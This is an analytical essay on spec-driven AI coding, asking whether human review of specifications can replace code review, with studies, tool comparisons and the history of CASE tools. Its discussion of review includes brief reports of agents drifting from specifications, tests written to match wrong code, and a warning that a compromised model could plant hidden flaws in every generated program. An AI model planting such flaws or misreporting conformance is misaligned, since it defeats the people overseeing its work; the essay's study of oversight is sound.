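# Will specification-first AI coding move human oversight onto documents nobody can verify?

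## What specification-first AI coding is and what verifying a specification involves

Specification-first development means writing down what software must do, in a document called the specification, before using artificial intelligence (AI) to produce the code. The specification is now usually a plain text file in the project's repository, the shared store for its code and change history. A coding agent, an AI system that plans, writes, runs and changes code with little human intervention, then produces the program from the specification. Most companies and writers in the field call this approach "spec-driven development", or SDD.

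Specification-first AI coding took shape during 2025 as an alternative to the looser habit of "vibe coding", in which a developer types a request, gets a block of code back and keeps it if it looks right. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI*, the September 2025 post that launched the company's toolkit Spec Kit, uses the example request "add photo sharing to my app". The request leaves many decisions open, so the agent guesses, and developers often discover the bad guesses only when much of the code exists. With a specification, the agent makes its guesses earlier and in ordinary language, so a developer can correct one by changing a line of text.

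Supporters of the method also want to change oversight, meaning human checking that can change or stop what an AI system produces. They want people to review the specification instead of the code. Critics compare this to two earlier attempts to have people maintain a description at a higher level than code. CASE (computer-aided software engineering) tools were products of the 1980s and 1990s for designing software in diagrams and data models, and some of them generated code. In model-driven engineering (MDE), prominent from about 2001, developers produce precise models as the main product, and programs generate the code from them.

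### From an aim to working code

For example, a website that asks people to log in has sessions, which are the periods when the site treats a visitor as logged in. The team running the site wants a session to end when the visitor walks away from the computer.

A developer states that aim to the agent in a sentence or two. The agent may ask questions before drafting the specification. OpenSpec's *Concepts*, the guide to one of the tools for this kind of work, contains the rule the team needs: "The system MUST expire sessions after 30 minutes of inactivity." A three-part scenario follows it. Given a logged-in session, when 30 minutes pass without activity, then the system ends the session and the user must log in again. Such scenarios are acceptance criteria, the stated conditions a piece of work must meet to count as correct.

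Next, the agent drafts a technical plan. For the session rule, the server might store the time of each visitor's last request and compare it with the clock. The agent then turns the plan into a task list: add the stored time to the session record, refuse requests from expired sessions, and write a test that moves the clock forward 31 minutes. Once the developer has read and approved these documents, the agent works through the tasks, writing code and tests. In GitHub's description of the process, the developer checks each document before the agent starts on the next.

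According to OpenSpec's *Writing Good Specs*, the agent usually drafts the specification and the developer sharpens it. The finished session rule doesn't show whether the developer chose the 30 or the agent filled in a common default.

The three best-documented tools divide the material in similar ways.

| Content | GitHub Spec Kit | Amazon Kiro | OpenSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim and scope | `spec.md` | `requirements.md` | `proposal.md` |
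| Required behaviour | `spec.md` | `requirements.md` | a `spec.md` with the additions, changes and removals |
| Technical approach | `plan.md` and supporting files | `design.md` | `design.md`, for changes that need one |
| Steps of work | `tasks.md` | `tasks.md` | `tasks.md` |

Spec Kit had 98,000 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users) after eight months, according to the developer blog ice-ice-bear (2026). It produces the most documents. Another file, `constitution.md`, holds principles that apply to every change in the project, such as a rule about testing. Microsoft's *Diving Into Spec-Driven Development With GitHub Spec Kit* (2025) explains that the planning step adds research notes, data contracts and a quick-start guide. Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, ended up with eight files in the folder for a single feature.

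Kiro uses three files and writes requirements in a fixed pattern called EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax), such as "when some event happens, the system shall respond in some way." OpenSpec keeps a main specification of the whole system's current behavior and puts each proposed change in its own folder. When the work is finished, the developer "archives" the change, which merges the new requirements into the main specification and moves the folder to an archive.

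A team can follow the Kiro, Spec Kit or OpenSpec workflow to the end without anyone having read a specification closely. In Kiro's *Requirements-First Workflow*, the developer confirms the requirements before the agent writes the design. But Kiro also offers Quick Spec, which runs all three phases with no approval between them, and Kiro's *Feature Specs* recommends it for well-understood features "where you trust Kiro's output". For Spec Kit, GitHub's *Quick Start Guide* describes a procedure in which the agent looks for unticked boxes on the reviewer's checklists before it starts on the code, and asks whether to go ahead if it finds any. The checklists are part of the full path of nine commands, and the guide's five-command path for smaller features omits the checklist command. OpenSpec doesn't require approval at any stage. OpenSpec's *Editing & Iterating on a Change* presents this as an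 advantage because a developer can reopen any document at any time, and OpenSpec's advice for teams describes reading the plan before the code as "convention, not enforcement".

### Three levels of rigour

The tools differ more in what happens to the specification afterwards. Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, tried Kiro, Spec Kit and Tessl, and sorted the approaches into three levels that other writers have since adopted.

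At the lowest level, *spec-first*, the team writes a specification before the code and uses it for the current task. Once the session rule works, the team no longer needs the file. If the team later wants a 15-minute limit, a developer writes a new request and the agent drafts a new file.

At the middle level, *spec-anchored*, the team keeps the specification alongside the code and changes both together. Piskala (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development*, recommends this level for most production systems and relies on automated tests to check that the code matches the specification. If someone changes a value from 30 minutes to 15 in the specification and its test but not in the code, the test fails and somebody notices. Piskala acknowledges that this depends on people updating the specification and its tests each time behaviour changes.

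The highest level is *spec-as-source*, in which people edit only the specification and a machine regenerates the code from it. For example, a developer changes 30 to 15 in the specification and never opens the code. Microsoft's training module *Review the spec-driven development approach* describes debugging as fixing specifications and states that "there's no gap—only transformation" between specification and code.

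Piskala argues that regenerating code from a specification keeps the two aligned by construction, and cites the car industry, where engineers build control algorithms as Simulink models, test them by simulation and generate C code that nobody edits by hand. But a conventional generator follows fixed rules, while a language model has to interpret prose. Böckeler generated code several times from one Tessl specification and got varying results, even though each specification covered only a single code file. Repeatability improved as she made the text more specific, which took several rounds of rewriting. Regenerating code with a language model removes the risk that someone edits the code and forgets to update the specification, but the model may still misread the specification.

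Placing a tool on this scale is harder than its marketing suggests. In late 2025 Böckeler judged Kiro mostly spec-first. GitHub described specifications that evolve with the project, but Spec Kit opened a new branch (a separate line of work in the repository) for every specification, which suggested that each one would last only as long as a single change request. GitHub has since made those branches optional, and its *Adopting Spec Kit in an Existing Project* has teams choose how specifications will age: as a fixed historical record, as a living contract, or as documents updated with discoveries from the code. OpenSpec merges changes into a main specification, so it is designed for the middle level from the start. Of Böckeler's three tools, only Tessl explored the highest level. It marked generated files with a comment telling people not to edit them.

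A bad sentence in the specification matters more in a spec-as-source team, where people look only at the specification, than in a spec-first team, where programmers still read and change the code.

### Validation and conformance

"Verifying a specification" can mean validation, which is checking that the specification says what people want, or checking conformance, which is checking that the code matches the specification. For the session rule, validation means checking whether 30 minutes is the right limit, while checking conformance means finding out whether the program logs people out at 30 minutes.

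OpenSpec's *Reviewing a Change* places one of the two checks before the agent writes any code and the other after. Other sources blur the distinction. Piskala ends the workflow with a phase named "Validate", which checks whether the code meets the specification, and the seven-step cycle in Microsoft's *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) ends with a step of the same name and content. Both are conformance checks in the sense used here. A manager who hears that a team has "validated" its work may believe that someone has confirmed the requirements, when the team has only compared the program with them.

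Software can do much of the work of checking whether code matches its specification, and ordinary tests do some of it. Spec Kit's `converge` command has the agent compare the code with the specification, plan and tasks, then add tasks for whatever is missing. The developer repeats this cycle until the agent finds no more gaps. OpenSpec's optional `verify` command produces a report. In its sample report, all eight tasks are complete and every requirement has matching code, but one scenario has no test. Developers can still close the change, whatever the report shows. Both commands rely on an AI system to read prose and judge whether the code matches it, so the checker can repeat a misreading made by the writer of the code. A formal specification, written in a mathematical language that a program can check code against, would replace that judgement with a stricter test.

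The tools support validation with prompts and reminders. Spec Kit's `clarify` command has the agent question the developer about vague points, and *Feature Specification*, the template for `spec.md`, has a marker for anything still undecided, such as how long to keep user data. Kiro can search the requirements for contradictions, ambiguities and gaps. These searches improve the text and can catch real mistakes, but a clear and consistent text can still specify the wrong thing. Whether it does depends on what people want, and an agent's only information about that is what somebody has told it or written down. Microsoft concedes that AI "cannot correct ambiguity that was never resolved".

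### Five ways the session rule can go wrong

Suppose the website belongs to a clinic where nurses share computers. The people responsible for patient records would have chosen five minutes if anyone had asked them, but the specification sets the limit at 30. The code enforces that limit and passes every test, so it conforms perfectly to a rule nobody wanted. To find the error, someone who knows the clinic has to read the sentence in the specification and notice that the number is wrong.

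Even if 30 minutes is the right timeout, "inactivity" is still ambiguous. Many web pages fetch new messages every minute with nobody at the keyboard. If the server counts those requests as activity, an abandoned computer stays logged in indefinitely. If it counts only clicks, it logs out a person who is halfway through a long document. The scenario doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because it just says that 30 minutes pass "without activity". OpenSpec's developers warn that a scenario which merely restates its requirement tests nothing, and their own example comes close to doing so. They suggest fixing a vague timeout by setting it to 30 minutes, which still leaves "inactivity" undefined. The agent will pick one meaning, and the code will match the specification either way. Microsoft describes a similar ambiguity within a team, where a product manager takes "notification preferences" to mean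 a switch for each channel, while the engineer builds a single on/off switch.

A third possibility is that *the specification leaves out a case the clinic needs*. Suppose a nurse has typed half a page of notes when the telephone rings, and the session ends half an hour later. Every sentence in the specification is correct, but it doesn't cover whether the system keeps the notes. OpenSpec's developers call noticing such an omission the most valuable catch in a review, since the agent faithfully writes down what the developer mentioned. Omissions are harder to notice than wrong numbers because readers have to think of the missing case from their own knowledge of the work.

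Even when the specification is sound, the code can fail if the agent departs from the specification while writing it, which is called implementation drift. For example, the specification might set a limit of 30 minutes and the agent might implement 60. A test that moves the clock forward 31 minutes exposes the error, provided that someone derived the test from the specification. If the agent also used 60 minutes in the test, the test passes. Böckeler encountered a less clear-cut case with Spec Kit. During planning, the agent wrote notes on classes (units of code) that already existed in the project. It later treated those notes as a new specification and generated the classes again.

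Finally, the specification and the code may both be right at release, but *a later change to the code leaves the specification out of date*. This is called specification decay. For example, after a complaint about security, a developer changes the limit in the code to 15 minutes but leaves it at 30 in the specification. OpenSpec's guide uses this same example to show how to make the change properly. The developer proposes a modified requirement, noting that the old limit was 30 minutes, and archiving replaces the old text with the new. Editing the code directly bypasses that process. OpenSpec's developers write that hand edits happen "constantly" and that either the code or the specification may be the one to correct. A program that compares the two can report the mismatch but cannot determine which number the clinic wants, so repairing a conformance failure may have to begin with validation.

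### Three readings of "nobody can verify"

The complaint that nobody can verify these documents has three possible meanings, and evidence for one of them does little to support the others.

"Nobody can verify" may mean that verification is *impossible in principle*. This is partly true of validation. What people want is partly in their heads and partly undecided, so there is no complete list to check the specification against. Reading it therefore cannot guarantee that it covers every case, though people who review code lack that guarantee too. The clinic's manager can still say definitely whether "30 minutes" is right.

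It may mean that verification *takes too much time in practice*, which depends partly on the length and number of the documents. When Böckeler asked Kiro to fix a small bug, it produced a requirements file with four user stories (short statements of what some user needs) and 16 acceptance criteria. Spec Kit's files repeated one another and the existing code, and Böckeler would rather have reviewed code. This is one engineer's trial of early versions, but GitHub acknowledged in its own launch post that "reading walls of text can be tedious". OpenSpec's developers estimate that a review takes two minutes, assuming the change is small and well scoped. In their advice on writing specifications, they say that "nobody will" review a change that would take an afternoon. Whether a review takes too long also depends on what it replaces. An hour spent on a specification is worthwhile if it saves a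 day of reading code, but much less so if the reviewer has to read the code anyway.

Or it may mean that people can verify a specification but don't. The session rule takes a few seconds to read, and a nurse could spot the problem with it. Yet OpenSpec's developers say the review before coding saves the most and is "the one people skip". They don't say how often this happens, and their product's value depends on that review. If they are right, shorter documents would only partly help, because people can approve those without reading them too. Kiro's Quick Spec also removes the pause in which people might have read them.

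## The case for reviewing specifications instead of code

Jain, who runs a company selling tools to engineering teams, argues in *How to Kill the Code Review* that agents now write more code than people can read. Jain wants rules against people writing or reviewing code. Instead, people would check "specs, plans, constraints, and acceptance criteria" before the agent starts and leave the code to automated checks. Other supporters add that a specification is shorter than the program, so a person can read all of it, and that reviewing it matters because an error in it reaches every program an agent generates from it.

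### More code than people can read

Jain reports that developers in teams that use AI heavily complete 21% more tasks and merge 98% more pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code), but that reviewing those requests takes 91% longer. In *An Introduction to Spec-Driven Development*, Brandt attributes the data to a June 2025 report by the company Faros AI, based on records from over 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. Faros also found 9% more bugs per developer and no significant link between AI adoption and company-level delivery. Developers quoted in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) likewise say that changes arrive faster and in larger units than reviewers can meaningfully inspect.

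This is good evidence that code review has become a bottleneck, but weaker evidence that reviewing specifications instead would fix it, because Faros didn't measure how long that would take people. Agents also draft the specifications, and they can write too much, as Böckeler found with Kiro.

An article from the publisher O'Reilly compares the change to the arrival of compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. Only a few specialists still inspect a compiler's output. Other people stopped because compilers follow fixed rules, but Jain concedes that language models deviate from instructions "frequently" and are unreliable when they check their own work. Jain therefore combines several imperfect checks. Several agents attempt the same task, and the best result is kept. The code must pass tests and fixed rules written before it. A separate agent that cannot change the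 code tries to break it. Each agent can access only the files it needs, and a person still reviews some changes, including any that affect login code, database structure or outside packages. The clinic's session limit would probably count as login code, so a person would review it despite the rule against human code review.

Jain also wants the tests to come from the specification rather than the agent's code. This strengthens the case for reading the specification carefully, because the tests will then enforce any wrong rule in it.

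### A coding agent that rebuilt itself

*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026) supports the argument with an experiment. Compiler writers have long treated it as a milestone when a compiler can compile its own source code. Monperrus, a professor of software technology at KTH in Stockholm, tested whether a coding agent could do the equivalent by implementing itself from a written description.

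A language model first wrote a 926-word specification for a small coding agent. The document covers the commands and settings the program accepts, how it handles long conversations and errors, and its central loop: send the task to a language model, run the tools the model requests, and return the results. Monperrus gave this to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and told it to implement the specification in a single Python file. The resulting program worked without manual edits. Monperrus then gave the new program the same specification and the same instruction, and it wrote another working version of itself. If F(s, a) is the program that agent a produces from specification s, the two steps are:

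agent₀ = F(s, Claude Code)

agent₁ = F(s, agent₀)

Monperrus checked both programs against the specification by hand and concluded that teams should focus on getting the specification right, since an agent can regenerate the code at any time. Monperrus argues that teams should review the specification in full and treat the generated files as disposable, so that specification review "replaces code review as the primary quality gate". For this to work, Monperrus recommends keeping a specification under 1,500 words, or 15 minutes of reading, and describing what the program does without naming libraries or data structures.

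The experiment shows that an agent can turn a short specification into a working program, and then do it again. It doesn't test the claim about review, because nobody searched the specification for mistakes, and the agent could have regenerated the program just as smoothly from a specification containing a bad rule. Because the generated program hands the difficult work to a language model, the second generation's success mainly confirms that the loop around the model works.

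Monperrus leaves open whether the technique scales. The specification for StrongDM's Attractor, the larger example in the paper, is about 34,900 words long and would take nearly six hours to read once at the recommended pace. Monperrus also warns that a compromised model could plant the same flaw in every program it generates, with no trace in the specification. The paper suggests fixing the model version and logging every generation as a defence, so somebody would still have to monitor more than the specification.

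### The million-line Codex project

As evidence at industrial scale, Monperrus cites an OpenAI team that built a product of about a million lines of code without writing any by hand. Monperrus describes the code as regenerable and the team's documents as the stable artifact, but the team's own account supports only part of that description.

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a software project that began with an empty repository in late August 2025. Over five months, three engineers, later seven, used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to open and merge roughly 1,500 pull requests. Codex wrote the product, its tests and its documentation, and hundreds of people inside OpenAI have used the product. Lopopolo estimates that writing it all by hand would have taken ten times as long.

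The team treats a folder of design documents, plans and product specifications as its "system of record". But Lopopolo never claims that anyone could delete the code and regenerate it from that folder, and doesn't describe anyone trying. A recurring agent finds outdated documents and proposes corrections to match "the real code behavior". This reverses Monperrus's arrangement, in which the specification has authority over the code.

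The engineers set priorities, turn user feedback into acceptance criteria and check outcomes, so they did not simply move their reviewing from code to specifications. They can review pull requests but don't have to, and agents do almost all of that reviewing. Human capacity to test the product became the bottleneck. For a time the team spent every Friday cleaning up poor code, until it wrote its standards down as rules and had agents do the cleaning. The project is evidence that a skilled team can ship an internal product without mandatory human code review, at least for five months. Lopopolo acknowledges that nobody yet knows how coherent such a codebase will remain over years.

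### How much shorter the specification is

In *AfterVibe*, Paltenghi and Chandra (2026) measured how much shorter specifications were than code for 72 real changes that developers at one company had made with an AI assistant. A language model wrote a specification for each change from the conversation and the resulting code. A second agent then tried to rebuild the change from the specification alone. Automated graders scored the rebuilt code out of six, giving three points for tests, two for specific required behaviours and one for overall agreement with the original.

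| Version of the specification | Average length in characters | Times shorter than the code change | Average score out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2,117 | 16.2 | 4.81 |
| Standard | 6,960 | 5.7 | 5.06 |
| Most detailed | 11,836 | 2.8 | 5.55 |

Shorter specifications produced less faithful code, although the detailed version did better partly because it copied names and values from the original code. With the standard version, 54% of the rebuilt changes passed all three kinds of check. Rewriting the weaker specifications for up to three rounds raised the average score to 5.74. But each rewrite used the original code and a list of failed checks, and a team building something new has no finished code to compare with.

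The specifications were also short because Paltenghi and Chandra asked for concrete detail only where an agent couldn't find it in the company's existing code. A person who reads only the specification therefore misses whatever the agent gets from that code.

Length is only a rough guide to reading effort. One change of more than 100,000 characters had a specification of under 10,000, but that specification contained 12 design decisions, 12 facts about the surrounding systems and 34 requirements, which could take a while to read closely. Paltenghi and Chandra leave whether people can use such documents for review to future work. The reviewer experiments discussed later begin to address that question.

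### Which errors reach every version

A plainly wrong statement in a specification, such as the clinic's 30-minute limit, ends up in every program that follows it. The effects of ambiguous or difficult requirements are harder to predict.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote a missile-launch decision program from one specification. This time, 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language were given the original specification. The 48 programs that passed an initial screen ran on a million random inputs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more should have failed together on about 115 inputs, but they did so on 429. Yet 27 of the 48 never failed, so a weakness in the specification doesn't necessarily make every program fail.

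The most common shared mistake concerned whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The correct test uses the smallest circle that contains the points, but many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but this requirement seems sound but difficult, and many agents got it wrong in the same way. A reviewer could reasonably have approved it, and only a test or a look at the code would have exposed the problem. A real ambiguity about how to measure an angle caused a smaller group of failures.

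Monperrus suggests finding ambiguities by giving a specification to two engineers or two models and checking whether their programs behave alike. This catches some ambiguities, but programs can also agree because they share a mistake. When Paltenghi and Chandra had agents rebuild the same change several times, a gap in the specification often led separate agents to the same wrong answer. Pairs of failed attempts were almost as similar as pairs of successful ones (0.86 against 0.89 on a text-similarity scale with a maximum of 1).

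Regeneration can also change things that the specification never mentions. In *Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (2026), Claude Code attempted each of a set of programming tasks three times and never listed the same outside packages in all three attempts. Outside packages can bring their own security flaws, so approving a specification once doesn't establish that the next program built from it is safe. A program's behaviour can be more consistent than its choice of packages. In *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code* (Di Santi, 2026), ten access-control programs generated separately from one fixed specification all passed the same tests, including 1,000 randomized requests. The program was small and its rules were unusually exact, and Di Santi still warns that a generator can break a specification "in ways no human sees, because no human reads the output".

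### Whether a complete specification is a program

An old objection is that a specification detailed enough to settle every behaviour is already a program, so reviewing it saves no work. Gabriella Gonzalez restates this objection in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026), using the specification OpenAI publishes for Symphony, its system for coordinating agents. OpenAI invites people to have an agent build Symphony from this specification. Gonzalez found that it lists database fields, gives an exact formula for the delay between retries and includes whole algorithms in near-code. The specification is a sixth as long as OpenAI's own implementation.

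Gonzalez asked Claude Code to build Symphony from the document in Haskell and got a program with several bugs. After fixes, it still made no progress on the sample task of creating an empty repository. This was one attempt in a less common language, and a better model might succeed with the same document, but the document would be no easier to read.

Hillel Wayne answers the objection in *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code*. A specification describes a set of possible programs, and code is one member of that set. Suppose someone asks for a website text box that converts miles to kilometres. The request leaves open which web framework to use and whether to multiply by 1.6, 1.61 or 1.609. If the person would be happy with any reasonable choice, the specification is already sufficient. In general, a specification is sufficient when the person would accept every program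 that satisfies it, however many there are.

I think Wayne is right about the logic. The clinic doesn't care how the server stores the time of a nurse's last click, so nobody needs to specify it.

Whether a page that refreshes itself counts as activity does matter, but it is hard to know that in advance. In Wayne's example, the person learns that the specification was sufficient by seeing the finished tool and liking it, and might not have learned this from reading the specification alone.

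Galois, a software company that specializes in mathematical verification, meets this problem with its clients. Its paper *Specifications Don't Exist* describes a typical client who, when asked whether the system should allow some behaviour, replies that they haven't thought about that situation. Galois spent several years trying to specify the PDF format precisely, and the result matched neither what existing PDF readers do nor an agreed view of what they should do. Specification review can therefore work without a complete specification, but the reviewer has to notice which missing decisions matter.

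### What people lose when nobody reads the code

In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is knowledge in the programmers' heads, which he called a theory of the program. People who have the theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the world, justify why it is built that way, and see how a new demand fits the existing design. Naur held that documents can't fully convey this knowledge, because recognizing that a new situation resembles an old one can't be reduced to rules.

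Naur's main example is a compiler that one group wrote and another group extended. The second group had the code, full documentation and the first group's advice. It still proposed several major additions that would have wrecked the design, even though the documentation discussed the facilities the group should have used. The first group spotted the problem instantly. Later programmers worked on the extended compiler without the first group's help, and after about ten years their patches had made the original structure useless.

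This is a problem for code review as well as specification review, since the second group had the code in front of it. Naur argued that people acquire the theory of a program by working on it alongside those who already understand it. Much of that understanding is therefore lost when people stop writing the code, even if they still read it. Naur advised a new team that inherits an abandoned program to discard the code and solve the problem afresh. Regenerating code from a specification is similar, but Naur expected the new team to learn by doing the work, and the team learns much less if an agent does it.

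Storey (2026) applies Naur's idea to AI coding in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*. One of Storey's student teams moved fast until the eighth week, when simple changes began breaking unrelated parts of its product. Nobody on the team could explain why it had made certain design decisions or how the parts fitted together. Storey distinguishes cognitive debt, the loss of shared understanding, from intent debt, the failure to record goals and reasons. A good specification reduces intent debt directly. Storey's remedies for cognitive debt include human code review and sessions in which developers explain code they didn't write.

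An experiment gives some idea of the size of the loss. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, had 35 people write one short piece of code themselves, generate another with an AI chat tool, and read only the description of a third. They then searched all three for planted errors. They found 88.5% of the errors in code they had written, 80% in code they had generated and 66.9% in code they hadn't seen before. Searches averaged about two minutes for their own code and just over four for the unseen code, which contained five errors instead of four.

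Working with the unseen code is closest to the position of someone who approves a specification and later has to repair the program. On tasks this small, the drawback looks modest, since using the AI tool saved about ten minutes of programming and added half a minute to the search. The experiment can't show how the gap grows in a large system or over several months. Practitioners' accounts in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) suggest that teams may not notice it growing, because the code works and the tests pass.

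Jain answers that people don't need to read code if agents can handle it. The Codex team works in much the same way. When the agent struggles, the engineers look for a missing tool or document and have Codex add it. This works as long as agents can diagnose their own failures. The less drastic *socialize the plan* (2026) accepts that human work is moving to the planning stage but criticizes Jain for losing the teaching and information sharing that code review provides. Its author's team now asks colleagues for feedback on the plan instead. That can keep people in agreement about what the system is for, but it gives them less practice tracing faults through the code.

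### Deciding by drafting

Writing a specification may be worthwhile even if nobody checks it afterwards, because the writer has to decide what the software should do. Galois calls it a cliché of its field that writing the specification uncovers most of the bugs. Engineers at Microsoft's internal IT organization report that writing specifications makes them clarify their thinking and settle ambiguities before any code exists. These are practitioners' impressions, but they are plausible. For example, a developer who has to define "inactivity" may realize that nobody has asked the nurses what should count as inactive.

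In *Structured-Prompt-Driven Development (SPDD)*, Zhang and Xia (2026) describe a similar benefit at Thoughtworks, where reviews have moved from "spot the bug" toward "check the intent". In their worked example, an AI-written analysis of a billing system included considerations the developers had missed. The final document specified method signatures, the exact form in which one piece of code calls another. This level of detail lends some support to Gonzalez's objection. The developers still reviewed the code.

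Gonzalez doubts that drafting will stay thoughtful when companies adopt it to save time, and the agents' role in drafting adds to that doubt. A language model wrote the specification in Monperrus's experiment, and Paltenghi and Chandra's specifications came after the code, too late to influence it. Such documents might still help a reviewer, but they don't make anyone think before the work begins.

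## What happened to CASE tools

In the 1980s, vendors of CASE tools encouraged developers to focus on design and leave more of the programming to software. A typical tool let analysts, who work out what a system must do, draw diagrams on screen. These included data models, which show what the system keeps records about and how those records relate, and data-flow diagrams, which show how information passes between the steps of a task. The tool stored the definitions behind the diagrams in a central database, called a repository or dictionary, so that everyone on a project could use the same definition of a term such as "session".

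For the clinic's website, an analyst might draw boxes for nurses and sessions, then add a step that ends a session after 30 minutes without activity. If that step used a "time of last activity" that was missing from the data model, the tool's consistency checks could detect the omission, but they couldn't detect that the clinic needed a limit of five minutes. Some products also generated program code and database definitions from the stored design.

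*Reuse and Productivity in Computer-Aided Software Engineering* (1991) sorts CASE tools into three categories. "Upper CASE" supported early work such as analysis and design, "lower CASE" supported coding and testing, and integrated CASE covered the whole process.

### What vendors promised and buyers wanted

*The Benefits of CASE* (Jones, 1991), a paper for clients of the consultancy Butler Cox, reported that suppliers claimed tenfold productivity gains and error-free applications. Worldwide sales of CASE tools nearly quadrupled between 1987 and 1990, to about $750 million a year, and buyers could choose from more than 1,000 products. The tools were expensive. One published budget for a US department of 200 developers came to nearly $6.5 million over five years, or about $6,500 per developer per year.

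Companies bought CASE tools for different reasons. Orlikowski (1991), in *Radical and Incremental Innovations in Systems Development*, studied two companies under invented names, with 120 interviews at one and 40 at the other. SoftCo, a software consultancy with 13,000 consultants, wanted to shorten projects, put fewer people on each, and rely less on technical knowledge of every client's machines. ChemCo, a chemical and petroleum company, wanted all its business units to share one set of data. An employee there said it had a great many customer databases.

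### Design tools slowed projects down and code generators helped

Jones used records from Butler Cox's clients to compare 320 projects that used CASE with 507 that didn't. Jones measured output in function points, which measure software size by what a program does for its users instead of how many lines it contains.

| Tools used | Projects | Function points per person-month, against projects without CASE | Errors, against projects without CASE |
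|---|---|---|---|
| Any CASE tool | 320 | Nearly 10% fewer | About 10% fewer |
| Analysts' design tools alone | 8 | About 25% fewer | Too few records to judge |
| Programmers' coding and testing tools | 140 | Fewer | About the same |
| Code generators | 30 | About 55% more | 35% fewer per function point |

Jones's figures imply that CASE projects spent nearly 25% more effort on design. In theory the extra effort should have saved time later, but Jones found that building the application typically took as long as before.

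Code generators did help. Programs built with them had more errors per line, but this was outweighed by how much more function each line provided. The evidence is thin, since only 14 of the 30 projects had error records and the companies chose where to use the generators. Jones also found that fourth-generation languages, which let programmers express common business tasks in fewer lines, raised productivity by up to 60%. The generators may therefore have helped more because people wrote less code than because they drew diagrams.

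Some clients reported large gains from CASE. Yorkshire Water believed it was delivering three times as much function in half the planned time. A regional bank of the French group Crédit Agricole attributed an 80% fall in system failures to its CASE tool and its own quality controls. But 70% of the clients surveyed got less from CASE than they had expected. The only benefit that exceeded expectations was better staff skills and knowledge.

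A longer study had similarly mixed results. *The effective use of automated application development tools* (Guinan, Cooprider and Sawyer, 1997) followed more than 100 projects at 15 large North American companies over four years and analysed the 57 that were completed and put into use. CASE tools made little difference by themselves. Teams that used both the tools and formal design methods heavily performed 50% better, while teams that used little of either produced more expensive systems that managers liked less. The successful teams differed in their methods as well as their tools, so the 50% doesn't measure what a company would gain by buying CASE tools.

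### The Defense Department's I-CASE programme

The US Defense Department planned to require a single set of integrated tools, called I-CASE, for the information systems it developed itself. It hoped for predictable schedules, fewer failed projects and widespread reuse of software. The contract committed the department to spending only $20 million, but could have been worth more than $1 billion over ten years.

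The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress, called the plan "risky and premature". Its report, *Defense Is Not Ready to Implement I-CASE Departmentwide* (1993), cites research by the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University that found little evidence that CASE consistently improved productivity. Vendors hadn't published any controlled studies to support their claims. Defense objected that the literature contained many reports of substantial gains. In reply, GAO did not deny that CASE could work, but pointed out that Defense's own risk assessment had found a moderate risk of no improvement in productivity or quality.

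GAO also repeated an estimate that CASE failed in 80% of the organizations that introduced it. The estimate came from unnamed industry experts through a Defense briefing, and GAO did not define failure or say how many organizations the estimate covered. The estimate is evidence of CASE's reputation in 1992, but a poor measure of how often it failed.

GAO's criticism of the department's planning is better supported. Defense had arranged 28 pilot projects to promote I-CASE with early successes. An official explained that they weren't meant to test its effectiveness, because Defense expected it to work. GAO recommended limiting purchases to what the pilots needed and using the pilots as real tests. The deputy secretary of defense imposed the limit on purchases in May 1993, a month before GAO published its report.

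The defence contractor Logicon won the contract in April 1994. The trade newspaper Government Computer News reported in *Defense drops bomb on lofty I-CASE plan* that by December 1995 the department had abandoned its plan to make I-CASE compulsory. The $670 million contract became a catalogue from which software teams could choose to buy individual tools. Paul Strassmann, who had championed the programme, said that it had been "watered down into a bazaar". Emmett Paige, the assistant secretary responsible, said that continuing the programme unchanged would be "a waste of critical dollars". Potential users had complained about the price of the tools and the workstations they required.

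The department gave up on a compulsory, integrated system, but it didn't conclude that the individual tools were useless. Strassmann thought the more important loss was the plan to train everyone in a common way of working.

### Purchases ran ahead of use

A widely repeated statistic holds that 70% of CASE tools are never used a year after their introduction. *How the Learning Curve Affects CASE Tool Adoption* (Kemerer, 1992) reports this figure, and also that another 25% are used by only one group and the remaining 5% are widely used "but not to capacity". Kemerer, then at MIT, attributes the numbers to "one study" without naming it, and the paragraph's only reference is Kemerer's own working paper from the previous year.

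The article doesn't report how many organizations the study covered or how it defined use. The percentages are round and add up to 100, which would mean that no company used any tool fully. They read more like an estimate than a count, so the 70% isn't reliable as a measured rate of abandonment.

Better evidence also suggests limited use. Among the Butler Cox clients that answered Jones's survey, 88% used CASE for something, but the tools supported only 27% of their development work. In a US survey of 300 organizations that Jones cites, 80% used CASE, but on only 10% of the work. Researchers who wrote to 2,740 US information-systems departments, which build and run their organizations' software, likewise found that many had bought CASE but very few used it every day.

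A later national survey drew replies from 350 US information-systems departments. Only 46 used CASE, while 59 had considered it and 245 didn't use it. The published charts reverse the labels, showing 304 adopters and 46 non-adopters. The smaller number of users is more likely to be right, because the article's figure of 43.42% of non-adopters matches 132 departments out of 304 but no whole number out of 46. *A Structural Model for CASE Adoption Behavior* (Rai and Patnayakuni, 1996) also describes adoption as persistently low. Departments that used CASE applied it to about 60% of the development tasks in the survey, but typically on only a few projects.

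Fichman and Kemerer named this pattern the "assimilation gap" in *The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation* (1999). If 80 out of 100 companies buy a tool and 20 put it into regular use, adoption is 80% when measured by purchases but 20% when measured by use. They measured the gap by comparing the curves of both totals over time.

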